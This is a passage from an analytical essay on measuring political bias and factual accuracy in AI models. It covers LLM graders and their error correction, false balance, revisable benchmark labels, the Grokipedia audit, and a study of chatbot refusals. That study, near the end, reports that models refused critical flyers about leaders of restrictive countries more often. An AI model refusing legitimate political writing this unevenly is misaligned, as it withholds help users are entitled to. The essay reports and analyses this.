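| Arrest rate | 25% | 20% | 85/200 = 42.5% |

The last figure estimates the arrest rate among the people whom only the lenient judge would release. This works only if the lenient judge would also release everyone the strict judge releases. If, for example, one judge worries more about drugs and the other about violence, the 200 are not a distinct group, and the figure is not the arrest rate of any actual group.

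The same data can test a model. The evaluator takes the 900 people the lenient judge released and has the model choose 200 of them to detain. The outcomes for the other 700 are on record. If 110 of them were arrested, the lenient judge and the model together did better than the strict judge, who released the same number and had 140 arrests. This comparison requires random assignment, but the judges need not agree about who is dangerous. It provides no information about the 100 people whom even the lenient judge detained.

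Sometimes an evaluator can wait for the outcome. A clinic that does not recall a woman may learn two years later that she had cancer, and anyone can check a forecast of next month's rainfall next month. This works only if the outcome eventually appears for everyone and the decision does not change it. The second condition fails for bail, since a defendant who leaves jail after a year may have lost a job and a home. The developer may also have replaced the model by the time the outcome is known.

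### Sensitivity and specificity of a grader

Where no label exists, evaluators often have a language model grade the outputs. A grader that looks for political bias can make two kinds of mistake. Its *sensitivity* is the share of biased answers that it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of unbiased answers that it passes. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, start from the formula that connects these to the result:

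observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Suppose 1% of answers are biased, and the grader has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. Among 10,000 answers, it flags 90 of the 100 biased ones and 495 of the 9,900 unbiased ones. The measured rate of bias is therefore 5.9%, nearly six times the true rate, and 85% of the flags are false alarms.

If the evaluator knows the sensitivity and specificity, rearranging the formula recovers the true rate:

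true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here the corrected rate is (0.0585 − 0.05) / 0.85 = 1%. Epidemiologists have used this correction, the *Rogan–Gladen estimator*, since 1978. When the fault is rare, a small error in the assumed specificity can change the estimate a lot. Assuming a specificity of 96% instead of 95% gives 2.2%, and assuming 94% gives a negative rate.

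People have to label some answers to measure a grader's sensitivity and specificity, so it might be simpler to have them grade a sample of the outputs directly. Lee and colleagues work out which method gives a more precise estimate for the same number of human labels, assuming unlimited machine grades. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, the corrected grader can be better only when both are above about 85%. At 90%, it is better only for true rates between 17% and 83%, which excludes rare faults. None of the seven graders they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two models' answers, was good enough to beat human grading, but GPT-4.1 mini did beat it on an easier benchmark.

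### OpenAI's estimate of 0.01%

OpenAI used GPT-5 Thinking to grade a sample of real traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT answers show signs of political bias. OpenAI does not report the grader's sensitivity or specificity. But if the grader flagged fewer than one answer in 10,000, its specificity on this traffic was at least about 99.99%, because even if every flag was a false alarm, there were too few to make it lower. That figure may not hold for political answers, which were presumably a small part of the traffic.

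The estimate reveals nothing about missed cases. A program that passed every answer would report a rate of zero. If there were no false alarms at all, a reported rate of 0.01% would be compatible with any of these:

| Sensitivity | True rate of biased answers |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.011% |
| 50% | 0.02% |
| 10% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 1% |

A capable model with detailed instructions is unlikely to have a sensitivity as low as 1%, but any grader could have trouble noticing slant that comes from leaving things out. OpenAI could measure sensitivity by adding answers with known faults to the traffic and counting how many the grader flags. Having people check a random sample would reveal little, because at a rate of 0.01%, only about one in twenty samples of 500 answers would contain a biased answer.

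### Agreement between graders

Developers often defend a grader by showing that other graders agree with it. Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.5 judge whether models helped both political sides equally, then repeated part of the test with other graders. GPT-5 agreed with Sonnet on 92% of the pairs of answers, and Claude Opus 4.1 on 94%. Human graders agreed with each other 85% of the time in a similar evaluation.

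Some of this agreement would happen by chance. The six models in the test averaged 89.5% on even-handedness. If that means Sonnet passed about 89.5% of the pairs, a second grader that passed the same share at random would agree with it on 0.895² + 0.105² = 81% of them. Agreement of 92% is well above chance, but less impressive than it first appears.

High agreement between two graders shows that they are reliable but not that they are valid, because both may make the same mistake. As with contradictory answers to two users, at least one grader must be wrong wherever they disagree. Disagreement on 8% of the pairs therefore means an average error rate of at least 4%, but the rate could be much higher. Two language models trained on much the same text could easily make the same mistake, such as treating one party's vocabulary as neutral.

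People may agree with each other less than the models do because they notice different things, some of which both models miss, so their lower agreement does not show that they are worse graders. To show that the grader is valid, a developer would have to check it against something outside it, such as answers the developer slanted on purpose or the opinions of readers from both sides.

### Correcting many machine grades with a few human ones

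*Prediction-powered inference* combines a large number of machine grades with a small number of human labels. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it for scientists who use machine learning predictions in place of expensive measurements. The estimate of an average is:

estimate = machine average on all items − (machine average − human average on the checked items)

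The part in brackets measures the machine grader's average error. Suppose the grader flags 31% of 10,000 answers as slanted. People then check a random sample of 500 and judge 150 of them (30%) slanted, while the grader had flagged 160 (32%). The grader's figure is 2 points too high on the sample, so the estimate for all 10,000 is 31% − 2% = 29%.

The advantage is a narrower margin of error. The human labels alone give 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 4.0 points. The interval for the combined estimate is:

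1.96 × √(variance of the grader's errors / 500 + variance of the grades / 10,000)

If the grader wrongly flagged 20 of the 500 answers as slanted and missed 10 that were, the variance of its errors is about 0.06 and the interval is plus or minus 2.3 points. Without the grader, people would have to check about 1,500 answers to get an equally precise estimate.

The method remains valid with a poor grader but stops being useful. With 100 false alarms and 50 misses among the 500, the interval would grow to 4.8 points, wider than if we ignored the grader. A later version, *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, 2023), fixes this by giving the machine grades less weight when they are poor.

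The basic method assumes that the checked answers are a random sample of the ones being evaluated. If people checked last year's answers and the model has since improved, the correction may be wrong even though the grader has not changed. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan–Gladen correction still works in that case, because it depends only on the grader's sensitivity and specificity. But it requires both to stay the same, and they can differ between the models being graded.

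Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured this using Youden's index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. A perfect grader scores 1 and a random one scores 0. On biology questions, Gemma 4 31B scored 0.53 when grading Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.18 when grading Gemma 3 12B. A second grader, Mistral Large, also graded Gemma 3 poorly, so the low score cannot be fully explained by both models being from the Gemma family.

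An invented example shows how this can reverse a comparison. Model A is right 70% of the time and model B 65%. In this example, the grader marks answers as correct or incorrect, so sensitivity is the share of correct answers that it accepts:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 70% | 65% |
| Grader's sensitivity | 80% | 90% |
| Grader's specificity | 80% | 70% |
| Accuracy according to the grader | 62% | 69% |
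| Corrected using model A's figures for both | 70% | 82% |

Model B is 5 points worse than A, but it appears 7 points better before the correction and 12 points better after it. Fiedler found a real reversal of this kind in the biology questions. Youden's index is 0.6 for both models in the example, so an evaluator who checked only the index would miss the problem. Fiedler therefore treats a similar index as necessary but not sufficient for applying the same correction to both models. Checking some answers from each model separately avoids the problem but requires more human labels.

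Both corrections assume that the human labels are correct. If the people who check the 500 answers share a political slant, the corrected estimate will reflect that slant, even if the interval is narrow.

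## Disputed facts and false balance

People checking a model's answers can correct them only if they know the facts, but experts, sources or the public sometimes disagree about what the facts are. A disputed question of fact still has an answer. For example, a vaccine either causes a disease or does not, even if millions of people are mistaken about it. What an objective output should contain depends on why people disagree.

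### Four kinds of factual dispute

| Why people disagree | Example | Objective output |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence is thin | Three small trials of a sleep supplement had mixed results | A probability well short of certainty, and the reason for the doubt |
| The evidence is strong, but one side rejects it | Whether the measles vaccine causes autism | "No", with an accurate report that some people believe otherwise |
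| Sources conflict over a detail | One archive says a bridge opened in 1923, another says 1932 | The better-supported year, with a note of the conflict |
| People define a term differently | Whether Crimea is "part of" Russia | The facts under each definition |

*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) observes that Russian state media stress who controls Crimea in practice, while Ukrainian state media stress internationally recognised borders. A model can accurately report both that Russia has controlled Crimea since 2014 and that most governments regard it as Ukrainian, but it should not suggest that governments are evenly split.

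Cattan and colleagues (2025), in *DRAGged into Conflicts*, sorted disagreements between web pages slightly differently. Annotators read the top search results for 458 questions, about nine pages per question. *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (2026), which uses the same data, lists the five categories: no conflict, complementary answers that can all be correct, conflicting opinions or research outcomes, outdated information, and misinformation. The annotators found no conflict for 161 of the questions (35%). "Outdated information" is a useful addition to the table above, because each of two conflicting sources can have been right when it was written. But "conflicting opinions or research outcomes" combines disputes that arise from thin evidence with disputes over values, and "misinformation" covers both a mistyped date and a campaign against a well-supported finding.

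People can disagree about which kind of dispute they are dealing with. Those who reject strong evidence usually say it is thin. When a model treats the vaccine question as settled, its output therefore favors one side, and the only way to justify this is to point to the number and size of the studies and whether independent methods agree.

### The cost of false balance

*False balance* means presenting two sides as equally credible when the evidence favours one of them. Suppose the evidence makes a claim 90% likely. One answer says so. Another gives each side a paragraph of the same length and concludes that opinions differ, which a reader may take to mean 50%. Their expected Brier scores, where lower is better, are:

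saying 90%: 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09

saying 50%: 0.9 × 0.5² + 0.1 × 0.5² = 0.25

A symmetry test, which compares the length, detail and tone of the two sides, would give the second answer full marks and the first a lower score. The American government's memorandum M-26-04 calls for both truth-seeking and neutrality, and on a question like this one, a model that passes a crude test of neutrality could lose marks for truth-seeking.

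False balance does less harm when the evidence is weaker:

| Probability given the evidence | Stating that probability | Saying 50% | Saying 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| 75% | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.01 |

When a claim is 60% likely to be true, an even presentation barely worsens the score, while a flat assertion worsens it much more. Above 75%, the even presentation is worse than the flat assertion. These results depend on the choice of score. A logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty for being certain of something false, so under that score it is never better to say 100% unless the claim is sure to be true.

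The 90% in this example is the probability that the claim is true, not the share of experts who accept it. If 90 out of 100 experts accept a claim but all rely on the same small trial, the claim may be much less than 90% likely to be true. The amount of space an answer gives each side is also a poor guide to how likely that side is to be right, since a writer may need three paragraphs to explain why a minority view is wrong.

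Telling a model to be balanced does not always produce false balance. In *When Roles Fail*, Dietrich (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 30 political statements with fact-checks and told it to read each one charitably, looking for a valid core even if the fact-check contradicted it. Claude did this five times per statement, and another model judged whether the resulting text was charitable:

| Claude's own rating of the statement | Charitable texts |
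|---|---|
| Verified or largely plausible | 44 of 44 |
| Opinion, or unverifiable | 18 of 35 |
| Selectively distorted | 0 of 71 |

The pattern arises partly because Claude produced the rating and the text in the same run and would naturally keep them consistent. Still, Claude seems to have followed the evidence over the instruction. The reverse happened when Dietrich told Gemini 2.5 Flash to be critical. In two of five runs, it defended the statement, supported by mainstream economic research, that rent control makes housing less affordable for new tenants in the long run. This tendency protects users from false balance when the fact-check is right, but a model would presumably abandon a true claim just as readily when the fact-check is wrong.

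### When the consensus is wrong

However, experts can agree on something false or declare a question settled too early. Doctors long blamed stomach ulcers on stress and acid, until Barry Marshall and Robin Warren showed in the 1980s that a bacterium usually caused them. In March 2020 the World Health Organization posted "FACT: COVID-19 is NOT airborne", but later accepted that the virus spreads through the air. An evaluator who had used either mistaken view as a reference label would have marked correct answers wrong.

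One reply is that a calibrated probability of 90% already allows for such cases, since one in ten claims given that probability will turn out to be false. On this view, the WHO's mistake was to express no doubt in its post.

Experts may be overconfident, so that claims they consider 90% likely are true less often than that. Saying 90% still gives a better Brier score than saying 50% as long as more than 70% of these claims are true, because 70% is halfway between the two. False balance would score better only if the experts were wrong more than three times as often as they expect. Famous reversals do not show how often experts are wrong, because people remember them and forget the many conclusions that held up.

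Agreement is also better evidence when people were free to disagree. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a report on a European language model, explains why the model's developers filtered Russian-language web pages on certain topics. Russian law effectively makes it a crime to publicly contradict the state's position on gay rights, for example, so pages on that topic mostly express one view. A model trained on them could present the legally enforced view as a consensus. Filtering also carries a risk, because whoever decides which agreement is genuine might remove views merely because they are unwelcome.

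These replies justify giving a consensus a lot of weight but not making it permanent, so the reference labels need some way to change.

### DeepFact's revisable labels

In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) built a set of labels for claims in long research reports written by AI agents. Anyone with better evidence can overturn a label. Specialists with PhD-level training checked reports in fields where they had published, and marked sentences as supported by the wider literature, contradicted by it or inconclusive. The researchers had hidden some sentences with known answers among the rest. About four-fifths of these contained a planted error, such as a missing qualification or reversed cause and effect.

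The specialists got only 60.8% of the hidden sentences right. Marking every hidden sentence "unsupported" would have scored about 80%, so their main mistake was probably trusting sentences with planted errors. Their score does not mean that they misjudge 40% of ordinary claims.

Huang and colleagues then revised the labels in four steps:

1. A model checks each claim and compares its verdict with the current label.
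2. Where the two differ, the model submits its verdict and evidence.
3. An expert compares this evidence with the recorded reasons for the label, and changes the label if the new case is stronger.
4. The researchers score the model against the revised labels.

They repeated this with three increasingly capable checkers:

| Round | Accuracy on hidden sentences | Claims that needed expert work | Share of expert time |
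|---|---|---|---|
| Experts alone | 60.8% | 621 | 65.5% |
| First audit | 80.4% | 361 | 21.1% |
| Second audit | 85.3% | 247 | 7.7% |
| Third audit | 90.9% | 182 | 5.7% |

In the first audit, the experts corrected 80% of their mistakes when the model was right and kept 83% of their correct answers when it was wrong, so they did not simply defer to the model. But the experts and the model had both been wrong about 11% of the hidden sentences, and the experts corrected none of these because a shared mistake never leads to a dispute.

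The revised labels may also favour the models that helped revise them. The researchers' own checker, running on GPT-5, was the challenger in the third audit and also scored highest against the final labels, at 87.2%. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that labels could drift towards a checker's style of reasoning, and they plan a new expert review whenever revisions exceed 5% of the verdicts. The method suits disputes in which the evidence exists but is hard to find. If the evidence is thin, the right label is "inconclusive", and more auditing won't improve on it without new research.

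### CommunityFact's labels from opposing raters

On the social network X, volunteers write short corrections, called Community Notes, for misleading posts. X displays a note only after enough contributors with differing viewpoints have rated it helpful. *CommunityFact* (Singh, Mujtahid et al., 2026) uses these notes to create reference labels. It selects notes from 2025 that still counted as helpful in March 2026, and uses GPT-5.5 to extract separate claims from 11,545 posts and their notes. It labels a claim false if the note refutes it and true if the note supports it. The resulting dataset contains 15,992 claims about politics and finance in five languages.

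The researchers had a sample checked independently, and 90.3% of the labels matched the checkers' own verdicts. The disagreements had three main causes. GPT-5.5 sometimes changed a claim slightly, such as from "the highest" to "among the highest". Some notes discussed the background to a claim without quite addressing it. Others dealt with questions such as the status of Kashmir, which the note and the checker had reasonably framed in different ways. These last disagreements are about definitions, which a true-or-false label can't capture.

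Agreement between people who usually disagree is better evidence than agreement among allies, who are more likely to make the same mistake. Stray and colleagues' definition of neutrality also relies on similar approval from both sides, but here the raters are judging corrections of fact. Approval works less well for facts, because a true statement can be unpopular. If one side rejects strong evidence, a note presenting it may never win enough support from that side for the claim to enter CommunityFact. The benchmark therefore probably contains few of the disputes in which false balance does the most harm.

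### Wikipedia's due weight and the Grokipedia audit

Wikipedia's neutrality policy requires editors to present each significant view in proportion to its prominence in reliable published sources, a principle called *due weight*. They do not have to decide who is right. Suppose 18 of 20 reliable sources on a drug say it works and two say it doesn't. The article should mainly explain the first view and briefly describe the second. It can leave out a third view found only on the manufacturer's blog.

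This avoids false balance on questions like the vaccine one, but Wikipedia can then be only as accurate as its sources. An encyclopedia that followed the rule in 1980 would have blamed ulcers on stress. Counting sources can mislead if the 18 all repeat one press release. Someone also has to decide which sources are reliable. Elon Musk has called Wikipedia "an extension of legacy media propaganda" because of the sources it accepts. His company xAI launched a rival encyclopedia, Grokipedia, in October 2025, and the language model Grok writes all of its articles.

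Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, compared the two encyclopedias' articles on 1,394 politicians who had served in government. Four language models rated each article on a five-point scale from "strongly biased against" to "strongly biased in favor". Averaged over the four, they rated 39% of Grokipedia's articles and 29.7% of Wikipedia's as biased in one direction or the other:

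| Grader | Grokipedia articles rated neutral | Wikipedia articles rated neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 15% | 35% |
| Grok | 66% | 70% |
| Mistral | 79% | 87% |
| DeepSeek | 84% | 90% |

Every grader, including the one that wrote Grokipedia, rated Wikipedia as more neutral. Without Claude's scores, however, the average gap falls from 9 points to about 6. Scores also vary far more between graders than between the two encyclopedias, so neither 39% nor 29.7% means much on its own.

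The direction of the bias also differed. Vlahos and colleagues used experts' scores for the politicians' parties and found that Grokipedia described politicians on the economic right more favorably and those who supported gay rights less favorably. Wikipedia described supporters of gay rights and of immigration somewhat more favorably. Ideology explained 22% of the variation in Grokipedia's ratings and 6% in Wikipedia's.

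The graders used a definition of neutrality modelled on Wikipedia's policy, which might favour Wikipedia. The researchers repeated the ratings for 100 pairs of articles without the definition, and 86% of the ratings stayed exactly the same. A more serious limitation is that each grader saw only the article, so it could assess tone but not due weight, which depends on what reliable sources say about the politician. An accurate article about a minister who took bribes may look biased against the minister. Vlahos and colleagues also did not compare the ratings with human judgements.

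### Criticism of Western and authoritarian leaders

The same difficulty arises with chatbots. Euronews' *AI chatbots more likely to criticise Western leaders than authoritarian ones* (July 2026) reported on a study by the Oversight Board, a Meta-funded body that reviews the company's content decisions. The researchers mainly measured something other than the difference in criticism that the headline describes.

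For the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), they put requests about leaders and governments to ten models, in English. Five of the places they asked about enforce laws against criticising the authorities: Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey. The other five do not: Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. These are the shares of requests that the models refused:

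| Request | Permissive places | Restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| A critical protest flyer or satirical limerick | 14% | 34% |
| A yes-or-no opinion | 41% | 41% |
| A text justifying or depicting violence | 94% | 92% |

AP's *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (2026) reports that Claude, for example, would make a pamphlet against Donald Trump or King Charles but not against the leaders of China, Saudi Arabia or Thailand. Overall, the odds of a refusal were about nine times as high for places with restrictive speech laws as for the others. The difference is statistically significant, but its size is uncertain because the sample has only ten places (the confidence interval runs from about 3 to 27). Speech laws can't fully explain the refusals, because Taiwan, which has free speech, had the fifth-highest refusal rate.

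When the models did give opinions, they were more likely to say that users should support the permissive governments and less likely to say there were good reasons to protest against the restrictive ones. The latter was often out of caution, as 57% of the answers that advised against protesting in restrictive places mentioned risk, compared with 12% in permissive ones. Answers about whether leaders had done a good job did not differ significantly between the two groups. So although the models were more willing to write criticism of the permissive governments, the opinions they gave of those governments were not generally lower.

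The leaders' records hardly matter for the flyers. Anyone who thinks a writing assistant should help all sides equally will object to the gap, and a worse record would, if anything, justify more criticism. The user's safety might matter, since someone could be imprisoned for a flyer in Thailand. But the requests came from an Australian internet address and contained no indication that the user lived in the country concerned. Repeating the test with users who say they live in Brisbane or Bangkok would show whether the models are responding to a real risk.

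Records do matter if the question is whether a model's *factual* answers are too hard on someone. Equal criticism of two leaders would be false balance if one had done far more wrong. Here is an invented comparison:

| | Leader A | Leader B |
|---|---|---|
| Documented failings | 10 | 30 |
| Failings the model mentions | 6 | 9 |
| Share of documented failings mentioned | 60% | 30% |
| Actual failings | 12 | 60 |
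| Share of actual failings mentioned | 50% | 15% |

The model criticises B more often than A, but it is much more lenient towards B relative to their records. The last two rows show a hypothetical case in which A's country has a free press that uncovers most failings, while B's press reports only half. An evaluator who knows only the documented failings would underestimate the leniency towards B. The evaluator would also have to weight the failings by severity, since a massacre should count for more than a broken promise.

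The models' training data could explain some leniency. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched a large public collection of Chinese-language training text for passages that matched articles the state had scripted or promoted. They found matches in 1.64% of all documents, but in up to 24% of those that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions. They then gave a small open model, Llama 2 13B, extra training on scripted news. After 6,400 articles, almost 80% of its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's. In a separate test of commercial models, human annotators who did not know the purpose of the comparison found the models' Chinese answers about China more favourable than their English ones in 75.3% of cases.

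The researchers accept that none of their findings is decisive on its own. Messing, a co-author, also says that the tests of commercial models date from 2023 and 2024, and that newer models complete phrases from state media more often than the older ones did.

Li and colleagues found that government-controlled outlets produced 39% of the state-media pages in English web data in 2013 and 93% in 2025. Much of the recent rise happened because independent public broadcasters, such as the BBC, began blocking web crawlers. State media of all kinds still made up only 0.19% of English pages in 2025, though the share was 17.8% in Uyghur.

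State media therefore seem unlikely to fully explain the refusals, which came in response to English requests and from models that tended to support the permissive governments. The Oversight Board does not identify a cause, but it suggests that training data may explain some of the weaker differences, and that the later stages of training, when developers shape a model's behaviour, are more likely to explain the consistent ones.

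A better test of bias would describe one act, such as jailing a journalist, and change only the name of the leader who ordered it. The method Finke and Casper used for company scandals could then separate a model's general harshness from its partiality towards particular leaders. Running the test in English and in each leader's own language would help show whether local sources affected the answers. If a model still judged the same act more harshly for one leader than for another, its answers would be biased.
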